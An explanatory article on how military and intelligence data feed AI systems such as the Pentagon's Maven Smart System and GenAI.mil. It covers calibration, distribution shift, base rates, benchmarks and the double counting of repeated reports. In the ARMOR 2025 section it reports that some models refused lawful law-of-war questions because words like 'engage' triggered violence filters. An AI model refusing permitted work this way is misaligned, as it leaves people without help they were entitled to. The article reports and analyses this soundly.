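# Military and intelligence data in AI systems: reliability, and government access to model internals

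## What the data streams are and how they enter an AI system

Military and intelligence data are the records that armed forces and spy agencies collect about other states, armed groups and events. They include phone calls, satellite photographs, radar tracks and informants' accounts of meetings. Much of this material arrives in data streams, which are continuing supplies of records from one kind of collection. People used to do nearly all the reading, listening and watching. In 2017 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) started Project Maven, a programme to pick out objects in drone video with software. By 2026 American officers were also asking commercial language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, about the battlefield. NATO allies use some of the same software, but the public record is mostly American.

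### The kinds of data

The list in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?* has six entries: signals, imagery, human sources, open sources, "measurement and signature" (readings from technical sensors) and geospatial intelligence. A former CIA analyst, Clark (2013), in *Perspectives on Intelligence Collection*, pointed out that no system actually collects geospatial intelligence; analysts make it by combining imagery with maps and other material. Cyber collection is missing from the list, and Clark found it hard to place. Planting hostile software on a computer and copying its disk involves no intercepted transmission, so it is not quite signals intelligence, and the agencies were still arguing over what else to call it. Leaving out geospatial products and adding cyber logs gives this:

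| Kind of data | Example | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted signals | A phone call between two officers about fuel | The speakers may lie or be wrong, and a translator may miss it |
| Imagery | A satellite photograph of a vehicle park | It shows that an object was there at one moment, seldom why, and it ages fast |
| Human reports | An informant's description of what a warehouse holds | Money, fear or hearsay can colour the account |
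| Public sources | A video of a convoy on social media | People repost old footage with new dates and places |
| Cyber logs | A server's record of logins from a foreign address | The address identifies a machine, and attackers borrow other people's machines |
| Sensor readings | A radar track, or the heat from an engine | Different objects can give similar readings, and few people can check the interpretation |

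Clark divides collected intelligence into words ("literal" information) and measurements ("nonliteral" information). Words can reveal what somebody intends, which measurements usually cannot, but people are less reliable than instruments. In the Second World War, General Rommel falsely told Berlin that he was short of supplies. The British intercepted the message accurately, believed it and attacked. Software that transcribed and translated the message perfectly would have delivered the same false claim faster.

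Measurements pose a different problem, because most officers can't read a radar recording and depend on whoever interprets it. Clark also noticed that people who receive intelligence tend to act on raw words simply because they can understand them. Language models blur this division between measurements and words. A model can turn a radar reading into a plain English sentence that reads like a report but rests on an interpretation the commander cannot check.

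Most of the work for AI is in what Clark calls mass collection, where machines process huge volumes of data and agencies distribute the results widely. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery.

### Weights, activations and three routes in

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a long calculation. It converts an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers. It multiplies, adds and trims those numbers through many layers, then converts the results into a label or a word. The weights are the multipliers, set during training. The activations are the intermediate results for a given input.

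Take a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, weights of 0.8 and −0.5, and a rule that turns negative results into zero:

activation = max(0, 0.8·x₁ − 0.5·x₂)

An image with x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.4 produces an activation of 0.6. With the same weights, an image with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.9 gives −0.29, which the rule turns into 0. Large models have billions of weights or more. To train one, engineers run examples through it, measure the error and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They find that direction from the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes with each weight. Anyone who holds the weights can recompute the activations for any input, so access to the weights is very important for inspecting a model.

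Military data reaches models by three routes, which differ mostly in what stays behind afterwards.

A specialised model takes sensor data directly. A computer-vision model, for example, takes frames of drone video and returns labelled boxes around the objects it detects. Engineers train it on images in which people have already marked the trucks and launchers, and this training changes the model's weights. Ordinary use does not change them, however much new footage the model processes. The detections are stored in a database outside the model.

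Retrieval gives a language model documents to use when it answers a question. Software searches a store of reports and copies the best-matching passages into the model's input, next to the question, and the model generates its answer from both. The passages exist inside the model only as input and activations, which are discarded when the computation ends (apart from short-lived caches that speed up follow-up questions). If an administrator deletes a report from the store, later searches cannot find it, but passages already retrieved from a sensitive document can remain in logs outside the model. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, offers retrieval from users' own documents and also keeps persistent chat histories, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026).

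Training on the data is the route that changes the model's weights. Engineers can train a new model from scratch or fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on selected data. If a report later turns out to be false, they cannot simply delete it from the model, because its influence is spread across many weights and mixed with that of the other training data. Anyone who can query the model may also be able to extract what it learned, whatever their clearance, which is one reason the Pentagon's plans to train models on classified material are contentious.

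### One sighting, from camera to commander

In practice a single piece of information can pass through several models. The case below is invented, but it follows the workflow in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the fullest public account of the Pentagon's main battlefield software. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

1. At 06:10 a drone films a road junction. A radio link carries the video to a ground station, along with the time, the aircraft's position and the camera's angle.
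2. AI acts. A computer-vision model processes the frames and returns a box around a dark shape, the label "missile launcher" and a score of 0.81.
3. Ordinary software uses the camera's angle to turn the position of the box into map coordinates, and files a record.
4. AI may act. The platform searches for other records close in place and time and finds a radar signal that an aircraft picked up at 05:50, two kilometres away. A fixed rule or a model assigns both records to one object. This is fusion, the combining of several data streams into one estimate or one picture.
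5. The detection appears on an analyst's screen inside a yellow box. The analyst accepts the label, corrects it or throws it out.
6. AI acts. An officer types a question: what has changed near the junction since midnight? Retrieval software fetches the records and a language model produces two sentences, the first of which is that a missile launcher arrived at 06:10. The score of 0.81 has dropped out.
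7. AI acts. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft that could strike the vehicle, by distance, time and fuel.
8. The commander looks at a map symbol, two sentences and a ranked list, and decides.

Suppose the vehicle was actually a cement mixer. Only the analyst at step 5 is assigned to compare the label with the picture, and all later steps use the label without checking it again. The quality of the analyst's check depends on how much time they have and how many other yellow boxes are waiting.

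### The Maven Smart System

The software behind steps like these grew out of Project Maven. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May 2026, Stanley (2026), the head of the Pentagon's AI office, recalled analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone feeds for tiny anomalies. Maven's engineers thought models could scan the footage and alert the analysts when something appeared. Stanley called the idea correct but insufficient, because good vision models were of little use to analysts who still had to switch between eight disconnected screens. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, said his people had spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Those figures sound more like an impression than a measurement, but his complaint is consistent with Stanley's.

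Google worked on Project Maven until 2018, when it withdrew after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, stepped in and built the Maven Smart System, which displays data from its sources on one map. Those sources, according to CSIS, include drone video, radar images, ground-based radar, signals intelligence and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen considerably. The system also takes in troop records, logistics data and supply status, according to Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026).

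A language-model layer on top of the platform lets users query documents they upload, build assistants, or look for patterns across thousands of detections. The first model used there was Anthropic's Claude. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon moved Maven to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that Maven's users liked ChatGPT better and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster. The model that writes the sentences in step 6 can therefore change while the rest of the platform stays the same.

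Stanley put the number of older systems Maven replaced at "eight or nine" in March and "six, eight, ten" in September, the latter according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. One of them is the Command Post Computing Environment, whose tasks Maven is meant to automate, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. Maven is also spreading well beyond targeting, and Stanley has mentioned supply chains, force readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

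Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by 22 September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). On 1 October the Marine Corps began offering accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon.

Much of the demand came from the war with Iran. Stanley credits Maven with helping the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. CSIS puts the number struck in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, ten times what was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. These figures measure speed, volume or staffing but not error rates, and a strike in the war with Iran hit a school at Minab.

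The government owns the data and the platform, which a contractor operates, but it has become harder to say who is in charge. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and in November the Pentagon's AI office, which runs Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office. Its new website names two officials. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven programme.

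### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a website where Pentagon staff chat with commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, and all three are approved for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Staff typically use the site for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

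The GenAI.mil portal is also the clearest public example of large-scale retrieval. In June 2026 the Department of War began moving the data from GAMECHANGER, its search engine for policy documents, into the portal, starting with Gemini. More than 1.6 million of the department's personnel used the portal in its first six months. By September it had over 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

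It is less clear how much all these people benefit from the portal. The department counts hundreds of thousands of AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task over several steps) on it. Yet an official who spoke to Vincent anonymously in September said that building agents there was impossible, and that 20 minutes at home with a privately paid Claude subscription accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The department and the official may mean different things by "agent", or access may vary between offices.

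### The January 2026 order

Maven and GenAI.mil can use only the data they are given access to. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sought to change the terms of that access in a memo setting out the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026).

Every military department and component had 30 days to give the AI office its current catalogue of data, system interfaces and means of access, at all classification levels. The under secretary for intelligence was to ensure parallel treatment of intelligence data on the same timetable. The AI office gained authority to order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that refuses a request has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can fix the problem or take it to the deputy secretary. A companion memo reorganised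 Advana, the department's existing data and analytics system, around a new War Data Platform, according to AFACPO's *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026).

A May 2021 Pentagon memo had already required the catalogues. Hegseth added a deadline and put the burden of proof on whoever withholds the data.

Hegseth gave his reasons three days later in a speech at SpaceX in Texas, which Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He argued that two decades of operations have given the US military data that no other armed force can replicate, but that too much of it is held in separate programmes and databases that operators, engineers and companies cannot access. He called "data hoarding" a national security risk. His other reason was the race with rival powers. In the memo, he told the department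 to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

There is a good case for part of this. Cukor's analysts did spend their days gathering records, and silos also cause mistakes, because a correction made in one database doesn't reach an officer looking at another. But *Pentagon embraces Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (Toropin and Klepper, 2026) quotes Hegseth telling his audience that "AI is only as good as the data that it receives", which supports more caution than he drew from it. A rush to open every database brings in stale, mistranslated and unverified records along with the rest. Somebody has to sort them, and the memo is unclear on that point. Hegseth wanted to eliminate "blockers to" a list of processes that includes test and evaluation, which could mean removing obstacles that slow testing or removing the testing itself.

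The order also doesn't specify what the department will do with the data. The memo's term, "exploitation", covers both building a search index and training a model. Staff can delete a bad record from a retrieval catalogue in an afternoon. If a model has trained on that record, its developers have to train it further, and they may never learn which answers the record affected. Toropin and Klepper could not establish in January whether the Biden administration's limits on AI use were still in force. Those limits, set in late 2024 when the administration told national security agencies to expand their use of AI, prohibited certain applications, including any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons.

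More data is going into more models used by more people. This raises the questions of whether those people can rely on the answers and who is allowed to look inside the models to find out.

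## What reliability means, and why tested accuracy can fail in the field

Reliability is how consistently a system does a particular job under the conditions in which people use it. The definition must specify the job because the same software may be good enough for counting trucks but far too error-prone for choosing which one to bomb. No laboratory score measures reliability directly, because nobody can list in advance the conditions a system will face. Developers usually publish test accuracy, which is the share of answers a model gets right on a fixed set of examples.

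Robustness is how well that score holds up when the inputs get worse, through fog, a damaged lens or a missing page. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, define perfect calibration in a way that comes down to this:

P(answer is correct | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

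If the vision model that gave the cement mixer a score of 0.81 were calibrated, 81 of every 100 boxes with that score would be right. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibrated" more loosely, requiring only that confidence be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A model that gives 0.99 to its right answers and 0.95 to its wrong ones meets that definition. An analyst could use those scores to sort a queue, but a commander who read 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right would be misled.

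The Brier score measures misplaced confidence. It is the average, over all answers, of the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. A model that gives 0.5 confidence every time scores 0.25, however many answers are right.

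A model can easily be accurate without being calibrated, or the reverse. One that is right 60 percent of the time and assigns 60 percent confidence to its answers is mediocre but calibrated, and officers can plan around it. If a model is right 90 percent of the time but assigns complete confidence to every answer, officers can't use that confidence to tell which tenth to check.

### When the conditions change

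Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested in and those it is used in. It can lower a model's accuracy even if the model itself hasn't changed. A hypothetical detector might find 80 percent of vehicles on clear days and 30 percent in snow. If 90 percent of the test images are clear and the rest show snow, it finds 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75 percent of vehicles. In a winter campaign where 60 percent of images show snow, it finds 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50 percent.

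For her 2026 book on Maven, the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson interviewed scores of the people who built and used it. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the book, reports that some models' success rates fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. A vision model learns whatever pixel patterns separated the labelled examples in training, including patterns in the background. Snow in Ukraine also caused trouble, as did Russian tanks with their turrets blown off.

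The enemy also adapts. An army that knows drones are overhead will start parking its launchers under trees, and images from before the change then teach the wrong lesson. (Decoys and other deliberate deception are a separate problem.)

Changing a camera's position can reduce a system's accuracy as much as using it in a new country. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", and he was more worried that "it was confident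 that it was right 90 percent of the time".

If that means an average confidence of 0.9, the program's Brier score was about 0.61, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 0.5 every time. Simpson's wording could also mean that the program was confident about nine answers in ten. He didn't say how many images were used, and the angle and the number of missiles changed at the same time, so the case is more an illustration than a measurement. Later retellings make the result sound firmer than it was. Air Force Times, for example, describes the 25 percent as a result "in real conditions", though this was a test of an experimental program.

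Simpson blamed the training data, but militaries can't always collect more of it easily. Driverless-car companies respond to failures by collecting more images, and they can photograph a pedestrian from any angle. Photographs of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get, so researchers increasingly generate artificial ones from the real images they have. The military also loses some of its own data. When Maven's engineers tried to build a model for hunting submarines, they found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after each mission.

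Training one model could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021 and 2022, the team cut more than 1,500 models down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues more generally that commercial AI succeeds in favourable institutional conditions that war may not provide.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Even when conditions don't change, a detector that seems accurate can produce mostly wrong alerts. In this invented example, a model examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. In the first case, it flags 90 percent of the launchers and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the other vehicles. In the second, bad weather cuts the detection rate to 60 percent and raises the false alarm rate to 15 percent.

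| | Good conditions | Bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 40 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 495 | 1,485 |
| Share of alerts that are launchers | 15% | 4% |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 85% |

The cause is the base rate, the share of launchers among all the vehicles. The 9,900 harmless vehicles outnumber the launchers 99 to 1, so a small error rate on them swamps a high success rate on the launchers. As a formula, with b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

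P(launcher | alert) = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. In this example, a program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate but would miss every launcher. A detector's "95 percent accuracy" therefore means little without the false-alarm rate and some idea of how rare the target is.

Bad weather also gives analysts more alerts to check. At one minute per alert, the 585 alerts in good conditions take just under ten hours and the 1,545 in bad weather take almost 26, a heavy load for the analyst who is supposed to catch the cement mixer. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's detections in a "rapid staccato" of "Accept. Accept. Accept." Accepting alerts that quickly is dangerous if most of the alerts in a batch are false.

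### Maven's published scores

The best-known figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven made correct identifications roughly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent, but Maven fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of the Bloomberg report, adds that the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data was weighted towards deserts.

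These figures are hard to interpret because "correctly identify" could mean the share of real objects that Maven found or the share of its labels that were right, and the table above shows how different those can be. The comparison also depends on whether the analysts worked from the same images and how long they had. Still, a 24-point gap in favour of people is large, and the drop in bad weather fits what Manson heard about snow.

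Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early deployment in Somalia, where it sometimes labelled clouds as school buses. Manson found that long after Maven reached Ukraine, it was still making ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 incorrect detections.

There seems to be no newer public comparison of Maven with analysts. The models have probably improved since 2024, given the funding and the steady supply of new images, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. The 60 percent figure describes Maven's target-recognition models, which CSIS treats as separate from the Maven Smart System. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT in that system would therefore not change the figure.

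### Language models on military questions

Language models are harder to grade because they return sentences instead of boxes. The easiest way to test them is a multiple-choice exam, and they do well on those. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, most of them small or old, on 519 questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81 percent for Mistral 7B to 95 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Some models refused to answer certain lawful questions, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their violence filters. The researchers recorded correct answers and refusals but not the models' confidence.

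One of their questions describes a target whose destruction would cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" military advantage, and asks for the main legal constraint. The correct choice is that the harm must not be excessive in relation to the advantage. A model can choose this answer and still be no help in establishing whether 15 civilians are in the building.

In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier defence benchmarks for mostly covering static knowledge or set scenarios. Their team, from Korea University and the arms company Hanwha Systems, built 973 multiple-choice and 2,638 open questions from US doctrine and ten years of official defence news. The reference answers still come from published text, but analysts often have to work out something that no document states. *CyberThreat-Eval*, a benchmark drawn from the daily work of a large company's security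 analysts, points out that analysts rarely receive their tasks as multiple-choice questions.

Models score lower when the test material is realistic, which is an example of distribution shift in text. Mezzi and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 350 real reports on hacking campaigns, averaging 3,009 words, and asked them to extract who attacked, when and how. Earlier studies had reported precision (the share of extracted items that are correct) of 83 to 89 percent, but on sentences or paragraphs of about 20 to 100 words. On full reports, precision averaged 76 percent, and GPT-4o missed 28 percent of the campaigns. Real reports mention other groups and attacks in passing, and the models confused these with the report's subject.

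The researchers could measure calibration only for GPT-4o, using the probabilities it assigned to its own words. They calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with 0 as perfect. The error for identifying campaigns was 0.25, and it rose to 0.48 after they fine-tuned the model on part of the same collection, at most about 245 reports. When they asked the model to recall from memory which software flaws a group had exploited, fine-tuning raised the error from 0.15 to 0.91, meaning that the model was nearly certain and nearly always wrong. Calibration improved on some tasks, such as extracting software flaws from a report. These models are now several generations old and the training set was tiny, so the results are weak evidence about GPT-6.2. They still show that further training on specialist material can damage calibration, which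 anyone planning to train on classified reports should check for.

The same researchers asked each question ten times to see whether the answers varied. They found less variation than their paper's title suggests. Average extraction scores changed by at most 0.02, which is small compared with the error rates.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models handle missing or contradictory information. The researchers built 136 scenarios from wars since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models for tactical decisions. Then they deleted 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the tactical details, or inserted contradictory reports. Performance fell severely as they deleted more details. It also fell when they compressed the models' weights to four bits each, as someone might do to fit a model on a vehicle's computer. Decisions by small models designed for such hardware violated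 the law of war in close to 70 percent of the relevant cases, while those by the best closed models mostly complied. Asking models to write out their reasoning first reduced violations. The four main measures did not include calibration.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports a more favourable result, from a test of models on the war with Iran. The war began after the models' training data ended, so they could not have memorised the outcome. At each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, the researchers gave models including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash the news published up to then, and asked for probabilities on 42 questions whose answers could be checked at least a week later. The models often reasoned well about military incentives, and were steadier on oil and shipping than on politics.

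The models' forecasts also differed on 27 February, the day before American and Israeli strikes began. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave considerable weight to reports of progress at the Geneva talks and rated diplomacy more likely than Claude did. Claude's stated reason was that the military build-up had gone too far for diplomacy. Claude's forecast was closer to what happened, but one such result is not much evidence of skill. The 42 questions are also too few to measure calibration, because sorting them into ten bands of confidence would leave about four per band, and a single escalation settles several questions at once.

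The best recent evidence on confidence comes from outside the military. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models had worse Brier scores than someone would get by guessing at random and honestly reporting the odds of being right.

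*Scalable Delphi* (2026) found much better calibration on a narrower task. Models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 predicted how often a hacking agent would succeed on a set of cyber tests, given descriptions and results for other agents. Calibration errors were only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. But the plausible ranges the models gave for their estimates contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the test. Rich, comparable data seems to help a model a lot with its central estimate, but less with judging how wrong that estimate might be.

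Models used for intelligence need to be able to express uncertainty, because "we don't know" is often the right answer. The University of Virginia's *Testing Time* (2025) tested 13 models on describing how data changes over time and found that they had difficulty expressing uncertainty. More time to reason often made their judgements more convoluted and less reliable. A review, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), concludes that models can draft reports, but that most published work stops short of producing a verified intelligence product. One system it covers had 96 percent of its citations right, but a correctly cited report can itself be wrong.

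All these tests use public material. Outsiders mostly don't know how models perform on intercepts or informants' reports inside the Pentagon's systems, and the question may not be settled inside the Pentagon either. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence unit says it is an open question how to verify that a model's summaries are objective and traceable to their sources, as the intelligence agencies' rules require.

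### Does AI face a weaker safety standard?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, think that these gaps would disqualify most other military equipment. The argument in Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers judge a safety-critical system against a risk threshold, a level of harm above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, who helped develop risk analysis for nuclear power, proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people.
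2. In a democracy, elected representatives and regulators settle how much risk is acceptable. Engineers estimate the risk and do not decide what is tolerable.
3. Nobody has agreed such thresholds for AI. AI companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with their own, and have used a race with China to justify moving fast.
4. The tests they offer instead measure a model's general abilities or probe it for harmful outputs. Neither gives the failure rate of a particular system in a particular use. Aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design, and there is no certificate for vehicles in general.
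5. Armed forces are nevertheless using such systems in targeting. Khlaaf and West's main case is Israel's use of AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls in Gaza, despite known weaknesses in Arabic.
6. Military AI therefore gets through at error rates that the normal process would reject.

Khlaaf and West's criticism of general tests is persuasive. A commander can't tell from a 95 percent score on ARMOR 2025 how often Maven's summaries are wrong, and a more capable model isn't automatically a safer component. But they overstate their case when they write that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. Maven's models performed worse in the Philippines but still found some targets, and the models that Li and colleagues tested interpreted a war that wasn't in their training data reasonably well.

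Khlaaf and West reproduce a standard scale of Safety Integrity Levels. The lowest level allows a safety function to fail in 1 to 10 percent of the cases where it is needed, and the highest allows 0.001 to 0.01 percent. A misidentified object is only loosely comparable to a failed safety function, but on that comparison neither Maven, at 60 percent accuracy, nor the human analysts, at 84 percent, would meet even the lowest level. A threshold that rules out the people already doing the job is hard to apply to one component. It makes more sense for the whole chain from camera to strike, including every human check.

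Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a standard for judging AI because AI fails in different and less predictable ways, and because safety concerns the harm from failures rather than how well a system does its task. Their argument supports testing for strange failures, but it doesn't justify ignoring how people perform without AI. A commander without the software still has to decide, with help from tired people. During the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike that didn't involve Maven killed ten civilians. Manson also describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a strike. When the team later ran the same video through Maven, it detected the man in under a second. Human analysts are also not the best that people can do. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) cites a forecasting tournament in which a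 team of trained forecasters beat professional intelligence analysts who had classified access.

Maven's supporters claim more than the evidence supports. One team member wrote that the Kabul victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project, which nobody can test. Another told Manson, about a friendly-fire incident in 2011, that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but the machine did worse than humans in the one published comparison.

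The case for faster fielding rests on the harm that delay could do. General Chris Donahue, who led Maven's use in support of Ukraine, told Manson that adversaries would make the choice for the United States. In CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, Admiral Brad Cooper credits AI tools with cutting processes from hours or days to seconds. Freedberg's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that in DASH-2, an Air Force exercise in July 2025, algorithms produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff. Some of the plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives a general's example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for cloudy weather, the kind of mistake that only an expert with time to read the plan would catch.

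Faster processing can also produce more errors even when the error rate falls. In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. To use invented rates, if 4 percent of the 1,000 were wrong and better software cut this to 2 percent of the 5,000, the error rate would halve but the number of wrong targets would rise from 40 to 100 a day. Manson also warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up.

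It is fair to compare the software with people, provided the comparison measures outcomes. A test would give analysts the same images in the same weather, with and without the software, and count missed targets, false alarms and the total number of people wrongly put at risk. It would not establish how many is too many, and Khlaaf and West are right that the supplier should not decide that.

Narrow uses of AI are easier to defend. Cropsey, an Air Force official who works on the service's battle network, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that operators can second-guess a model when they have a good intuition of what its results should look like (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*). An analyst knows what a box drawn around a truck should look like, but it is much harder to know what a two-sentence summary of 179 sources should say.

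## Combining sources: repeated reports, old records and the Minab school strike

Whether a summary of 179 sources is safer than a summary of one depends on how many of the 179 found things out for themselves. Combining sources helps because different sources usually make different mistakes. Suppose a camera, a radar receiver and an informant each mistake a harmless vehicle for a missile launcher 5 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong about one harmless vehicle in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If the radar operator and the informant are only repeating what the camera showed, all three will be wrong about one in 20.

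### The rule for combining reports

The rule for combining reports is a form of Bayes' theorem, and it is easiest to use with odds. (A probability of 1 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 99.) Each report has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such a report turns up when the claim is true than when it is false. A detector that flags half of all launchers and 5 percent of other vehicles has a likelihood ratio of 10. For three reports:

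posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

The prior odds are the odds before any report came in, and the posterior odds are the odds after all of them.

The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent given the truth. Three honest reports about a real launcher will tend to agree because the launcher is there, which is consistent with this condition. The condition fails if, when there is no launcher, one person's mistake makes the next person more likely to repeat it.

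Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1 percent, and three reports each favour it 10 to 1. The reports might be independent, or they might all repeat one source. In an intermediate case, the second and third writers might have read the first report but also checked briefly for themselves, so that their reports could each favour the claim 2 to 1.

| How the three reports are related | Posterior odds | Probability |
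|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |
| Two writers leaned on the first report | 40 to 99 | 29% |
| All repeat one source | 10 to 99 | 9% |

An officer who has the three documents but doesn't know how they are related can't tell a near-certainty from a long shot.

The exact rule for dependent reports takes each likelihood ratio in light of the reports already counted:

LR₂ = P(report 2 | claim true, report 1) / P(report 2 | claim false, report 1)

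If the second report is a copy of the first, it would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. Its probability is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Treating the copy as new evidence is called double counting.

The same error can easily end up in several reports without anyone lying. In the earlier example, a vision model labelled a cement mixer a missile launcher. An analyst might mention the launcher in an evening report, a language model might include it in a summary for headquarters, and a neighbouring unit might cite the summary in its own assessment. If an officer then asked Maven about the junction, the retrieval software could return three documents with different authors, dates and wording. Software can easily delete exact duplicates, but paraphrases are much harder to catch, and language models have made them very easy to produce.

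Repeated reports can look like independent confirmation even without AI. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies told the president that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, relying almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented the story. The presidential commission that investigated the failure in 2005 also criticised the daily briefings for senior officials, because their constant repetition gave an impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

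### When nobody knows what overlaps

Engineers who track aircraft and ships encountered the same problem with numerical estimates. Two radar stations that keep exchanging position estimates will soon be sending each other's data back. If each treats the other's estimate as independent, both become increasingly certain of the position even without new measurements.

The standard cautious answer is covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann (1997) set out in *A Non-divergent Estimation Algorithm in the Presence of Unknown Correlations*. Call the two estimates a and b, and their error variances (the average squared errors) A and B. For independent estimates, the combined variance C is given by 1/C = 1/A + 1/B. Covariance intersection uses a weight ω between 0 and 1 instead:

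1/C = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B

c = C × (ω·a/A + (1 − ω)·b/B)

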